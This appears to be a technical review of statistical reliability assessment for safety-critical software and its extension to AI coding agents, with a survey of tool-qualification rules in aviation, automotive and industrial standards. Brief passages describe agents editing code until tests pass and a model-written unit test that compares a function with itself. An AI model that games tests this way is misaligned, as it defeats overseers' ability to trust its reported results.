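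Mathematical proof is another source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini expected the tools to improve, but a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. They found that combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the strictest targets need. They advised designing the wider system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time took this approach and did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

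### Targets that testing can meet

The acceptable failure probability per use depends largely on how often the software will have to work. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) calculated the chance that a system completes its service life without a failure, for different failure probabilities per use.

| System | Uses over its life | 1 failure in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
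|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection, 2 demands a year for 30 years | 60 | 94% | 99.94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| One type of airliner, 400 aircraft for 30 years | 3.6 million flights | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| One model of car, a million sold, 10 years | 3 billion trips | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | 5% |

If the reactor system handles a few thousand test demands without failure, it has a better than 90% chance of completing its service life without one. No feasible test could give the same assurance for the car. The figures are based on the assumption that any failure is unacceptable, but many failures in a car do no harm.

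A modest reliability target proved easier to support at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its protection software was first required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the plant's safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the software on other evidence, and operational testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

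Computers have also made long tests practical for some kinds of software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test setup at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million takes 4.61 million failure-free tests, or about four hours on one core. The oracle, an executable version of the specification, took up most of the test time. The software under test could have handled about a million cases a second. Some programs are small enough to test completely. One that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, which a 32-core machine can try within a day.

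Ashmore also explains why a rough estimate of software's failure probability is useful. Suppose an accident happens if a mechanical part fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The part fails with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the backup with a probability of 1 in 100. Engineers often give software an absurdly low failure probability, such as $10^{-31}$, which makes the mechanical part look like the main risk. If they can justify only 1 in 100 for the software, the software and backup both fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the risk from the part, so engineers should improve the software or its backup first.

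These results apply to software that responds to separate demands. Ashmore notes that for software that runs continuously, the same calculation gives 4.61 million hours instead of 4.61 million tests, which "is stretching the bounds of plausibility".

A short test can still find a fault that could cause a disaster. Bertolino and Strigini mention that the first Space Shuttle software had a fault that caused a synchronization error in more than 1 start in 100. One realistic test would have exposed the Ariane 5 guidance fault, which they say was certain to destroy the mission.

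### Continuing after a failure

The Sizewell B utility planned to run 5,000 demands and wanted no failures. Littlewood and Wright calculated that 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 1 in 1,000. If a demand fails, the developers have to find and remove the fault, because no regulator would license a reactor system with a known fault. The team then needs to know how long the next test should be.

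Treating the repaired software as new and repeating the 4,602 demands ignores both the earlier successes and the failure. Ignoring the successes may be cautious, but a team that ignored each failure and kept repeating the test would eventually pass it by luck. Littlewood and Wright instead count every demand and every failure since testing began. Under their first rule, a team with one failure needs 6,635 demands in total. If the failure came on demand 1,000, the repaired software must get through another 5,635 without failing.

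Oddly, if the failure comes on the last of the 4,602 demands, this rule makes the next test only 2,033 demands long, less than half the original length. The second rule avoids this by requiring about a 99% chance that the software will survive its next 46 demands, rather than limiting the failure probability. The first test is the same length, but a failure then requires much more additional testing.

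| Failures so far | Total demands under the first rule | Total demands under the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the second rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the original one, no matter when the failure occurred. Littlewood and Wright prefer this rule for safety-critical systems, partly because an operator wants to know how the system will perform in future. A limit on the failure probability that holds with 99% confidence leaves a 1% chance that the true value is higher, possibly much higher, without showing by how much.

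Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair worked, but optimistic if the repair introduced a new fault, which could be far worse than the old one. Littlewood and Wright saw no easy way to model that risk and left the problem open.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

A team usually knows things about its software that test results don't show, such as how carefully people reviewed the design. Bishop and colleagues studied what can be concluded from such knowledge when an expert states only that they are confident, with probability $1-x$, that the probability of failure on demand is below $y$.

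To be safe, the team has to assume the worst case that fits this statement. With probability $1-x$, the failure probability is right at the limit $y$, and with probability $x$, the software fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy$$

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the software fails less than once in 2,000 demands, so $x$ is 0.01 and $y$ is 0.0005. The result is 0.010495, or about 1 failure in 95 demands. Most of that comes from the 1% doubt, so a stronger claim held with the same confidence would hardly change it. Bishop and colleagues describe engineers who are 99% confident in a figure of 1 in 100,000 and then treat 1 in 1,000 as certain, although the formula justifies only about 1 in 100. To claim 1 in 1,000, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident in a figure of 1 in 10,000.

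Only 50 failure-free demands reduce the bound for the first expert from 0.010495 to 0.000573. These successes rule out software that always fails. The worst remaining case is software that fails on about 2 demands in 100, and the successes also make that less probable.

However long testing continues, the bound never falls below the expert's own figure of 0.0005, because the expert has not said how probable any smaller value is. The bound can fall further if the expert assigns some probability to the software having no faults, which may be reasonable for a very simple, formally verified function. If the expert is 90% sure at the start that the software has no faults, the bound falls to a tenth of the original figure after a few hundred failure-free demands.

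The bound applies to a single demand. Bishop and colleagues warn that a team cannot use it to calculate the chance of surviving many demands, because the worst case over a long period is different. The values of $x$ and $y$ are also matters of judgment, and the bound is unreliable if they are chosen carelessly.

### How the statistics go wrong in practice

Ladkin wrote after a query from industry about Annex D, which gives guidance on using an operating record to assess existing software. The annex particularly recommends this approach for operating systems, but Ladkin considers it close to infeasible for them. In a typical case, a company wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system that has logged 100 million failure-free hours, more than twice what the table above requires at 99% confidence.

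The rule treats every hour as having the same chance of failure, but an operating system may be almost certain not to fail just after it starts and almost certain to fail once a crash is under way. Counting everything from start-up to shutdown as one trial would solve this, but the company would need a log of every input and its timing. It would also have to show that future use will bring the same mix of inputs, and Ladkin sees no practical way to do that.

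Two of Ladkin's cases show how an operating record can miss a cause of failure. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it stops doing its normal job. Developers may leave these sessions out of the records they give to customers. If that combination occurs occasionally in the new application, the software will fail there despite an excellent record. In the other case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

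Daniels and Tudor object more generally that the chance of failure is hardly ever the same from one run to the next. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows. The first 65,535 runs succeed, which by the zero-failure rule would support a failure probability below about 1 in 22,000, but the next run is certain to fail.

The method remains valid in this example if trials are counted correctly. Strigini and Littlewood treat the program's stored state as part of the input, so 65,535 executions without a reset form one long sequence and count as one trial. Ladkin accepts the method for systems that return to a known starting state after each demand, as some reactor protection systems do. Daniels and Tudor also accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing.

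Their example about leap years is harder to answer. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours without a failure. A thousand copies running over the same period would collect 35 million failure-free hours, which would seem to support a rate below 1 in 11 million hours, but all thousand would then fail on the same day. The copies run through the same dates, so their hours are not independent evidence. Running more copies shortens a test only if the cause of failure is unrelated to the date, the time since start-up, or anything else the copies have in common.

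Daniels and Tudor would rely on disciplined development and formal proof instead. They point out that in nearly 30 years of service with DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, investigators had not blamed any airliner loss in passenger service on software failing to implement its requirements. This is strong evidence about the industry's methods as a whole, but it does not give a failure rate for a program that has never flown. Littlewood and Strigini said in 1993 that only very long operational use could show that a product had such a low failure rate.

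Software has contributed to airliner crashes when its requirements were wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software followed its requirements and pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. A test oracle based on the same requirements would have passed this behavior, no matter how many tests the team ran.

### The argument after twenty years

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its main point still valid. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate very long tests. But when a team can easily run millions of demands, uncertainty about whether the simulator is realistic and the oracle correct may be greater than the uncertainty left by the number of tests.

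Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that they had set no fixed limit on how low a failure probability a team can demonstrate, although other authors often credited them with one, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. What a team can show depends on the system and on how much evidence it can collect. Some people had cited their paper to defend certifying software without quantifying its reliability, on the grounds that the numbers were unattainable. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because a calculation that shows how little confidence the evidence supports is useful to the people deciding whether to rely on a system.

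If they were writing the paper again, they would say more about confidence in a claim, as distinct from the claim itself, and would treat careful development and proof as evidence that a program may have no faults at all, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. Engineers had two decades of experience with formal methods, but nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B had needed an overall failure probability of 1 in 10 million, and a proposed new British reactor's needed 1 in a billion.

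## Where the statistical assumptions fail for AI agents

A long run of clean tests limits a failure rate only under certain assumptions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, list the ones that IEC 61508 states for safety functions that act on demand:

- The test cases have the same distribution as the demands in service.
- The test runs are independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure.
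- An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs.
- There are more than 100 test cases.
- No test case fails.

A reactor protection system comes close to meeting all the statistical assumptions. Engineers can draw the test cases from a profile of plant emergencies, and the software normally resets after a shutdown, so every test starts from the same state. Each simulated emergency should end in a shutdown, so failures are easy to spot. Engineers also assume that all the tests run the same software.

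All of these assumptions become harder to justify when a team wants a failure rate for a coding agent itself, rather than for one frozen program, perhaps so that people can review less of the agent's work.

### What a reliability claim has to specify

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define a model's reliability as the probability that it responds without failure over a stated number of future tasks, in a stated kind of use. If the tasks come independently from an operational profile $\pi$, then

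$$R(n,\pi) = \Pr(\text{success on all } n \text{ tasks})$$

For a model that succeeds on 99% of tasks, $R$ is 90% for 10 tasks and 37% for 100.

The HIP-LLM method weights each type of task by how often it is expected to occur in use. It replaces the single prior distribution of ordinary Bayesian analysis with a range of priors, so its results are also ranges. It covers only models that start every task in a new session. Its developers say that agents whose tasks affect each other through memory or tools need a different kind of model.

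Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adopts this definition, which he helped to write, and lists ten things an assessor must settle before making a claim. Four define the measurement: the claim itself, its unit (a task, a conversation or an hour), what counts as a failure, and the oracle. Four describe use and behavior: the random process behind the failures, the dependence between outcomes, the operational profile, and different wordings of the same request. The last two are the statistical method and how long the claim stays valid.

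Zhao illustrates a complete claim with an invented customer-support assistant. A company accepts a given version of the assistant only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. If tests give an estimate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 2.9%, the company must reject that version because the upper limit is above 2.5%, even though the estimate is below it.

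Zhao's article is a research agenda for language model services rather than agents, and nobody has validated its scheme as a whole. For agents, Zhao suggests that the unit could be a complete run, with fixed rules for when it ends and what the team resets afterward. The assessment would also have to count unacceptable side effects, even if the final answer looks right.

The steps within a run depend heavily on each other, but this is not a problem if the team treats the whole run as the unit and scores it once, as a success or a failure. Dependence between runs is still a problem.

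### Benchmark tasks and a firm's own work

Zhao places benchmarks made of hard, curated tasks closer to debug testing than to operational testing. They expose weaknesses well but do not reproduce any particular user's mix of work. For example, the Python issues in SWE-bench Verified may have little in common with the C code that controls an infusion pump's motor.

The mix of questions can matter more than the choice of model. In the HIP-LLM experiments, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first test, the model would answer 87% of them correctly and would get ten in a row right 26% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would answer 59% correctly and get ten in a row right only 0.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90% and 84% on the same tests, so its success rate would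 be about 89% with the first mix and 85% with the second.

These mixes were illustrations. The researchers had no records of real use, and in their main experiments they weighted each test by its number of questions. Firms rarely sample their own code changes either, partly because every sampled change needs a working environment and a way to judge the result. The kinds of changes may also shift once an agent is in use, because people will probably give it harder work if it does well.

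A team can correct for an unrepresentative mix of test tasks if it knows the mix that occurs in use. Zhao mentions importance sampling, in which testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then give them less weight in the estimate. Such corrections work only for kinds of work that appear in the tests. If the tests leave out a kind of change that makes up 2% of a firm's changes, the agent might fail on all of them, so no number of clean runs on the other 98% can support a claim that the failure rate is below 2%.

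People can also write the same request in many ways. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the formatting of prompts for LLaMA-2-13B and found that its accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. That is an old and fairly small model, but the problem applies to any agent that a team tests on one version of each task. A customer and an engineer would describe the same bug differently, and fifty runs on the engineer's description would not measure how the agent handles the customer's. Adding reworded tasks helps only if they resemble what people write.

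### Tests that miss failures

The rule of $3/n$ for $n$ clean runs assumes that the oracle catches every failure. Suppose that the agent fails with probability $p$ and that the tests catch only a fraction $d$ of the failures. The chance of an observed failure in one run is then $pd$, and the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-pd)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

With a perfect oracle, 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the tests catch half of the failures, the limit rises to 1 in 500, or to 1 in 100 if they catch a tenth. More runs can make up for a weak oracle only when the fraction of failures it catches, $d$, is above zero and the team knows roughly what it is.

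For code, $d$ is hard to measure. A defect that the tests missed does not appear in the test record and may not cause a failure until years later. A team could estimate $d$ by planting known defects and counting how many the tests catch. Catching 45 of 50 would put $d$ above about 80% with 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean runs would support a limit of about 1 in 800. This estimate would hold only if the planted defects resembled the agent's own mistakes.

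The value of $d$ also depends on the agent. Suppose half of an agent's bad patches crash, which the tests always catch, and the other half contain timing faults, which the tests never catch. For this agent, $d$ is 50%. If a new version stops writing patches that crash, $d$ drops to zero, and passing every test provides no evidence about the timing faults. Letting an agent run the team's tests while it works also lowers $d$. The agent can keep editing until the tests pass, so most of the remaining failures are ones they cannot detect.

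Zhao cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues with three families of language models. The versions trained to follow instructions were more often correct, but they also gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. People checking the answers overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. If the same is true of code reviewers, $d$ will be lowest on the hardest tasks, where the agent probably fails most.

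Judging only the final patch also misses some failures. According to Huo and colleagues, many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory. An agent might copy a password into a log or change a shared database while producing a correct patch. They report that only 7% to 8% of the tests in open-source agent projects check security, performance or other qualities beyond basic function.

Tests that reject correct work, as some in SWE-bench do, make the agent look worse than it is. This is safer than accepting incorrect work, but it can lead a team to turn down a good agent.

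### Runs that fail together

Reactor software returns to a known state between tests, but an AI agent's runs can share many of the same conditions, including service faults like those that affected Anthropic's users in 2025.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the service an agent runs on is faulty on 5% of days. The agent fails half of its tasks on those days and none on other days, so its true failure rate is 2.5%. A team that runs 300 tasks in one afternoon has about a 95% chance of seeing no failures, and would then claim a failure rate below 1%. A team that runs five tasks a day for 60 days has only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Both teams run 300 tasks, but the first samples the service on only one day.

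Coding agents also carry state from one task to the next. Some keep notes between sessions, and all of them leave code in the repository that later tasks build on. A poor design in one task can therefore cause several later failures. Benchmarks restore the repository before each task, so they do not measure this effect.

Using the same model everywhere also links failures across codebases. Suppose one agent maintains 1,000 codebases and makes an average of one bad change a day across all of them. It might spoil one codebase each day, or it might spoil all 1,000 on a single day about every three years, perhaps after an update to a library they share. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but a firm could cope with one bad change a day far more easily than with a thousand at once.

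Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, extended HIP-LLM to sessions in which the model's earlier answers stay in its context. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark tasks, each series in one conversation, and then fitted a hidden Markov model. It treats a session as always being in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own success rate, and allows the state to change after any task.

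The model chosen for Claude's reasoning tasks had three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. Based on the fitted transition probabilities, a session would stay in the best state for about 45 tasks on average and in the worst for about 16. Failures would therefore come in clusters, and a short run of successes might mean only that the session was in the best state.

Ignoring such clusters can make an estimate look far too precise. In simulated data with built-in dependence, the method that assumed independent outcomes gave an interval 0.024 wide, while the hidden Markov model gave one 0.162 wide. But the hidden Markov model's interval was almost as wide, at 0.146, when the simulated outcomes were independent, so a wide interval from this model is not in itself evidence of dependence.

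The evidence for dependence in the real sessions is weak. On tasks held back from the fitting, the three-state model gave Claude's reasoning results a probability only about 1.2 times as high as the one-state model did. When the researchers shuffled those results, which should remove any dependence on order, the interval stayed about as wide. For Claude's coding tasks, the one-state model predicted best, so the researchers found no sign that one outcome affected the next. But these were short, self-contained Python problems, and a session in a large codebase may behave differently. The researchers call their work a proof of concept.

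*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a conservative Bayesian method that does not need an exact model of the dependence between tests. The method includes the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation and gives a limit on the probability of failure on demand after tests without a failure. A team can also reduce dependence by spreading runs over several weeks and many projects and by clearing the agent's memory between runs. Clearing the memory is appropriate only if the agent will also start fresh in service.

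### New versions of the agent

The system under test includes everything that affects the agent's behavior. For a language model service, Zhao lists the model's weights, system prompt, sampling settings, document retrieval, filters, caching and routing. An agent also has a harness, tools and permissions. A change to any of these can make earlier results less relevant, as can a change in the users or the scoring, even when the agent stays the same.

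Responding to a failed test is also harder with an agent. Developers can remove the fault that made a reactor program fail, but an agent's mistake may have no single removable cause and may not recur on the next run. If the team rewrites the prompt to prevent the mistake, it has a new agent with no test record. To keep the existing record, the team has to leave the agent unchanged, count the failure, and use a test plan that allows some failures.

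In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao note that IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this is too strict because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, "but a little less so".

This argument is weaker for agents than for ordinary programs. A new model is a large change because it replaces every weight. Even a small edit can matter, as Anthropic's instruction to keep messages short did. A team therefore needs some evidence that the new version is no worse on the team's own kind of work. It can often test again from the beginning, because the success rates it needs from an agent are usually modest and take hundreds of failure-free runs to show, rather than thousands.

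### Agent changes to software with a good record

Retesting is a bigger problem when an agent edits software that has worked for years, because the team will want to keep relying on the old program's record.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much of the old record an assessor can keep. Regulators already use similar ideas. The US Food and Drug Administration approves some medical devices as "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety. The researchers found no formal version of these ideas, so they wrote one. Let $c$ be the assessor's confidence that the new system's probability of failure on demand is no higher than the old one's. If the old probability is known to be $p_A$, then the chance that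 the new system fails on its next demand is at most

$$1-(1-p_A)\,c$$

With $p_A$ at 1 in 1,000 and $c$ at 90%, this is about 1 in 10. The remaining 10% of doubt includes the possibility that the new version fails every time, which a few tests without a failure would rule out.

The table gives the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand for an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. In the last two rows, the assessor also thinks there is a 50% chance that the old system never fails.

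| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Chance that the old system never fails | After 10 clean demands | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | not stated | 1 in 195 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | not stated | 1 in 585 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 99% | 50% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 34,000 |

The old record is most useful when the new test is short. After ten clean demands, an assessor who started with no opinion about the new version would put its chance of failure at about 1 in 12, compared with 1 in 195 in the first row. After 1,000 clean demands, the two figures are nearly equal. As with the previous section's bound for a single program, the figures in the first two rows never fall below the assessor's figure of 1 in 1,000. The figure keeps falling only if the assessor has some confidence that the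 old system is faultless.

Littlewood and colleagues show that treating a new version as exactly as good as the old one can be too optimistic, even if everyone is sure that it is no worse. Suppose the old system fails on either 1 demand in 1,000 or half of all demands, and both are equally likely. If the new version has the same two possibilities, ten demands without a failure almost rule out the bad one, and the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 670. Now suppose the new version is better in the bad case and fails on only 1 demand in 20. Its faults are then more likely to stay hidden during the test, so ten clean demands no longer rule that case out, and the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 51.

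Salako and colleagues suggest basing $c$ on how often similar fixes, under similar approval procedures, have made a system less reliable. For an agent, this means tracking its accepted changes for long enough to find the harmful ones. A stronger argument is possible when a change only adds an independent monitor that can trigger the safety action, because the new system should then fail only on demands where the old one would also have failed. A team could let an agent make such changes with little loss of confidence, although the monitor could still cause unexpected problems.

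Confidence also falls as changes accumulate. If each change has a 1% chance of adding a dangerous fault, as in the example in the first section, after 50 changes the team can be only about 60% confident that the program is no worse. For the assessor in the first two rows of the table, the worst-case chance of failure is then about 40% before any new test. After 1,000 demands without a failure, it is about 1 in 830. The retest therefore matters much more than the exact value of $c$, provided that the demands on the software have not changed and the oracle can recognize a failure.

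### Modeling problems or reasons to give up

Some engineers would conclude that a failure rate is the wrong measure for agents. Standards already differ on how far to trust failure rates for ordinary software. DO-178C, as quoted by Daniels and Tudor, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as how fast testers find defects, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. But IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level.

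Zhao argues that agents and language models call for "more careful modelling, not a different meaning of reliability". People who rely on an agent still need to know how often it will fail, however hard that is to estimate. Engineers have faced most of these problems before, including uncertain operational profiles, correlated tests and changes of version. Zhao accepts that the data will sometimes fit several models equally well. An assessor should then report a conservative limit, or say that the evidence does not support the claim.

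A rough calculation shows why the number is still useful. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 runs without an observed failure, which would normally support the conclusion that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the tests catch 80% of failures, and related tasks halve the information in the runs (a design effect of 2), the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1 in 400. If 1% of the firm's work is also of a kind the tests never covered, the agent might fail on all of it, which raises the limit to about 1.25%, or 1 in 80.

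Most of that 1.25% comes from the work the tests don't cover. Another 3,000 runs without a failure on the same tasks would lower the limit only to about 1.1%. Extending the tests to half of the uncovered work, with equally good results, would lower it to about 0.75%.

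## What certification standards ask of a tool that writes code

A team that verifies an agent's code as thoroughly as any other code does not have to show how reliable the agent is. Tool qualification becomes necessary when the team wants to drop some of those checks.

### Check the output or qualify the tool

Tool qualification in aviation dates from DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the airborne software standard. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, quotes its purpose, which is to ensure that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2003), turned the rule into three questions in its Order 8110.49:

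- Could the tool insert an error into the software, or miss one that is already there?
- Will the tool's output go unchecked by other verification work?
- Does the team use the tool's output to meet or replace one of the standard's objectives?

The team should qualify the tool if all three answers are yes. Even a tool that often makes mistakes needs no qualification if other verification work checks everything it produces.

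*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) describes the same choice for cars and aircraft, between verifying a tool's output and using a qualified tool. According to the paper, a qualification covers only one application, and the tool's user is responsible for the qualification. A vendor can help by supplying a kit of documents and test reports, but it cannot sell an agent that is already qualified for every project.

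Most teams have chosen to check the tool's output rather than qualify the tool. Kornecki reports that teams had successfully used many development tools on certified aircraft projects without qualifying them. DO-178B already required verification after each step of development, so a team gained little from the much larger effort of qualification.

### How each standard grades tools

DO-178C, the current edition, sorts tools by the harm their errors could do, and its companion DO-330 sets out what the team has to show. Criterion 1 covers tools that could insert an error because their output becomes part of the airborne software. Criterion 3 covers tools that could only fail to detect an error, such as a program that checks code against a coding standard. Criterion 2 covers the same kind of checking tool when the team also uses its results to justify cutting other work. For example, a team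 might run fewer tests because it uses an analyzer that looks for arithmetic overflows.

The criterion and the level of the airborne software together give one of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Level of the airborne software | Tool writes part of the software (criterion 1) | Tool's checks justify dropping other work (criterion 2) | Tool replaces only the check it performs (criterion 3) |
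|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to the FAA's order, checking tools face less strict requirements than tools that write code because they can only miss errors that someone or something else has already made. Two processes therefore have to fail before an error reaches the aircraft, whereas a tool that writes code can introduce one directly.

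The levels differ greatly in the effort they require. According to Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, qualifying a tool that generates code takes about as much effort as developing the airborne software itself. TQL-5 requires no data from the tool's developer. The user writes down what the tool must do, tests it in the setting where it will run, and analyzes its known problems. TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does and more detail about its architecture.

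ISO 26262 covers tools in Part 8. The team assesses whether a malfunction of the tool could affect safety (the tool impact) and how likely the development process is to prevent or detect the tool's errors. Together these determine a tool confidence level, from TCL1, which needs no qualification, to TCL3. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) lists four ways to qualify a tool: experience from earlier use, an evaluation of how its developer built it, validation by testing, or development under a safety standard. The project it describes validated an existing verification tool as a black box, using a set of test cases.

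IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general industrial standard, sorts tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that ends up in the executable program. T2 tools support testing and verification, and T3 tools produce output that contributes to the executable. The team needs evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification, from a history of successful use, validation, or both. Without that evidence, the team has to control the effects of the tool's faults. The European railway standard uses the same three classes.

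### What "deterministic" has meant

DO-178B allowed teams to qualify only deterministic tools, defined as those that produce "the same output for the same input data when operating in the same environment" (quoted in Kornecki). An agent that samples its words at random does not meet this definition.

The FAA, however, called that reading of the rule too restrictive in its 2003 order. It treated a tool as deterministic if the team could show that every possible variation of the output for a given input was correct. Its example was a drawing tool that stores diagrams in tables and produces output in an order that depends on where the tables are on the disk. The user cannot control the order of the output, but can show that it is correct. Tools that affect the final executable image, the machine code that goes into the aircraft, still had to produce identical output every time.

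The FAA revised the order in 2018, and the new version refers to DO-330, so the 2003 text shows what the regulator once accepted and may not settle a case today. DO-330 still covers determinism. FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), an explanatory paper from a user group of the two bodies that publish the standard, lists what an applicant has to tell the authority about a tool, including any "means to ensure the determinism of the tool", even at TQL-5. An agent's operator would therefore have to explain how the agent achieves repeatable results.

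A team could make an agent repeatable by fixing its seed and using repeatable arithmetic. The Air Current, an aviation publication, notes that a frozen machine-learning model on suitable hardware may be deterministic. But this would satisfy the wording of the old definition without giving engineers the assurance they get from a deterministic compiler. A compiler applies the same translation rules to every program, so a passed test is evidence about other programs that use those rules. An agent that gives the same answer to the same prompt may still give a very different answer if one word of the prompt changes.

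The FAA's wider reading does not help much either. To show that every patch an agent might write for a task is correct, a team would have to check each possible patch. Checking only the patch the agent did write is far easier, and a team that checks it in full does not need to qualify the agent.

### An agent that drafts code for full verification

If an agent writes a function for a flight-control computer, and the team reviews the code against its requirements, tests it and measures how much of it the tests exercise, as it would for human-written code, the agent needs no qualification under DO-178C. Under ISO 26262, the agent gets the lowest confidence level because this process is very likely to detect its errors. Under IEC 61508, the agent is still a T3 tool because the class depends on where the output goes. The verification can, however, serve as the means of controlling the agent's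 faults.

Run-to-run variation does little harm here, because the aircraft carries one stored version of the code and the evidence concerns that version.

The full set of checks can still find problems in agents' code that benchmarks do not measure. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, points out that under DO-178C any code without a requirement behind it counts against the applicant, even if it works. An agent that adds a helpful option nobody requested would therefore create extra work for the applicant.

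Variation becomes a problem if the team stores the prompt and has the agent regenerate the code for each build. The agent is then part of the build process, like a compiler, and the next build may contain a different program from the one the team tested. The FAA's 2003 order required identical output in this situation.

Tests also have to actually check the code. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives the example of a unit test that a language model writes for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected value by calling the same function, so it compares the function with itself and can never fail. Such a test looks valid in a report and can raise measured coverage without checking anything, so people have to review the agent's tests as well as its code.

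### An agent whose code gets fewer checks

If the team now wants to drop code review for the agent's changes because the agent has done well so far, the agent falls under criterion 1 and needs TQL-1 for Level A software. Under DO-178B, the FAA's list of work for such a tool included testing it in normal and abnormal conditions, analyzing its possible errors, and measuring how much of its own code the tests exercise. Measuring code coverage would be nearly meaningless for a language model. The software that runs the model executes much the same instructions for every prompt, so a few prompts would cover most of it, but the behavior that matters depends on the model's weights.

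The lack of a specification is probably a bigger obstacle to qualifying a coding agent than random sampling. Pothon describes how a team qualifies an automatic code generator, a conventional program that translates a design model into source code. The tool's requirements define every translation rule. The developers verify the rules, then test that the generator applies them correctly. An agent has no such list, so developers have no complete specification to verify its behavior against.

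A qualified code generator can replace most reviews of the source code, but the team still has to measure the program's longest running time and memory use and confirm that the generator processed every input file.

Companies that rent out models would also have to disclose a great deal about them. Kornecki warned in 2007 that vendors rarely reveal how their tools translate designs into code, and that without this information qualification was "most likely doomed" unless the team had built the tool itself.

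ISO 26262 is more flexible, because it lets a team validate a tool by testing it as a black box. If an agent completes 100 validation tasks without an error, its error rate could still be about 3% by the zero-failure rule. If the team then accepts 200 of its changes with reduced checks, about six of them could be wrong. Unlike a compiler, an agent may also fail a test it has already passed, so its validation plan needs repeated runs as well as varied tasks.

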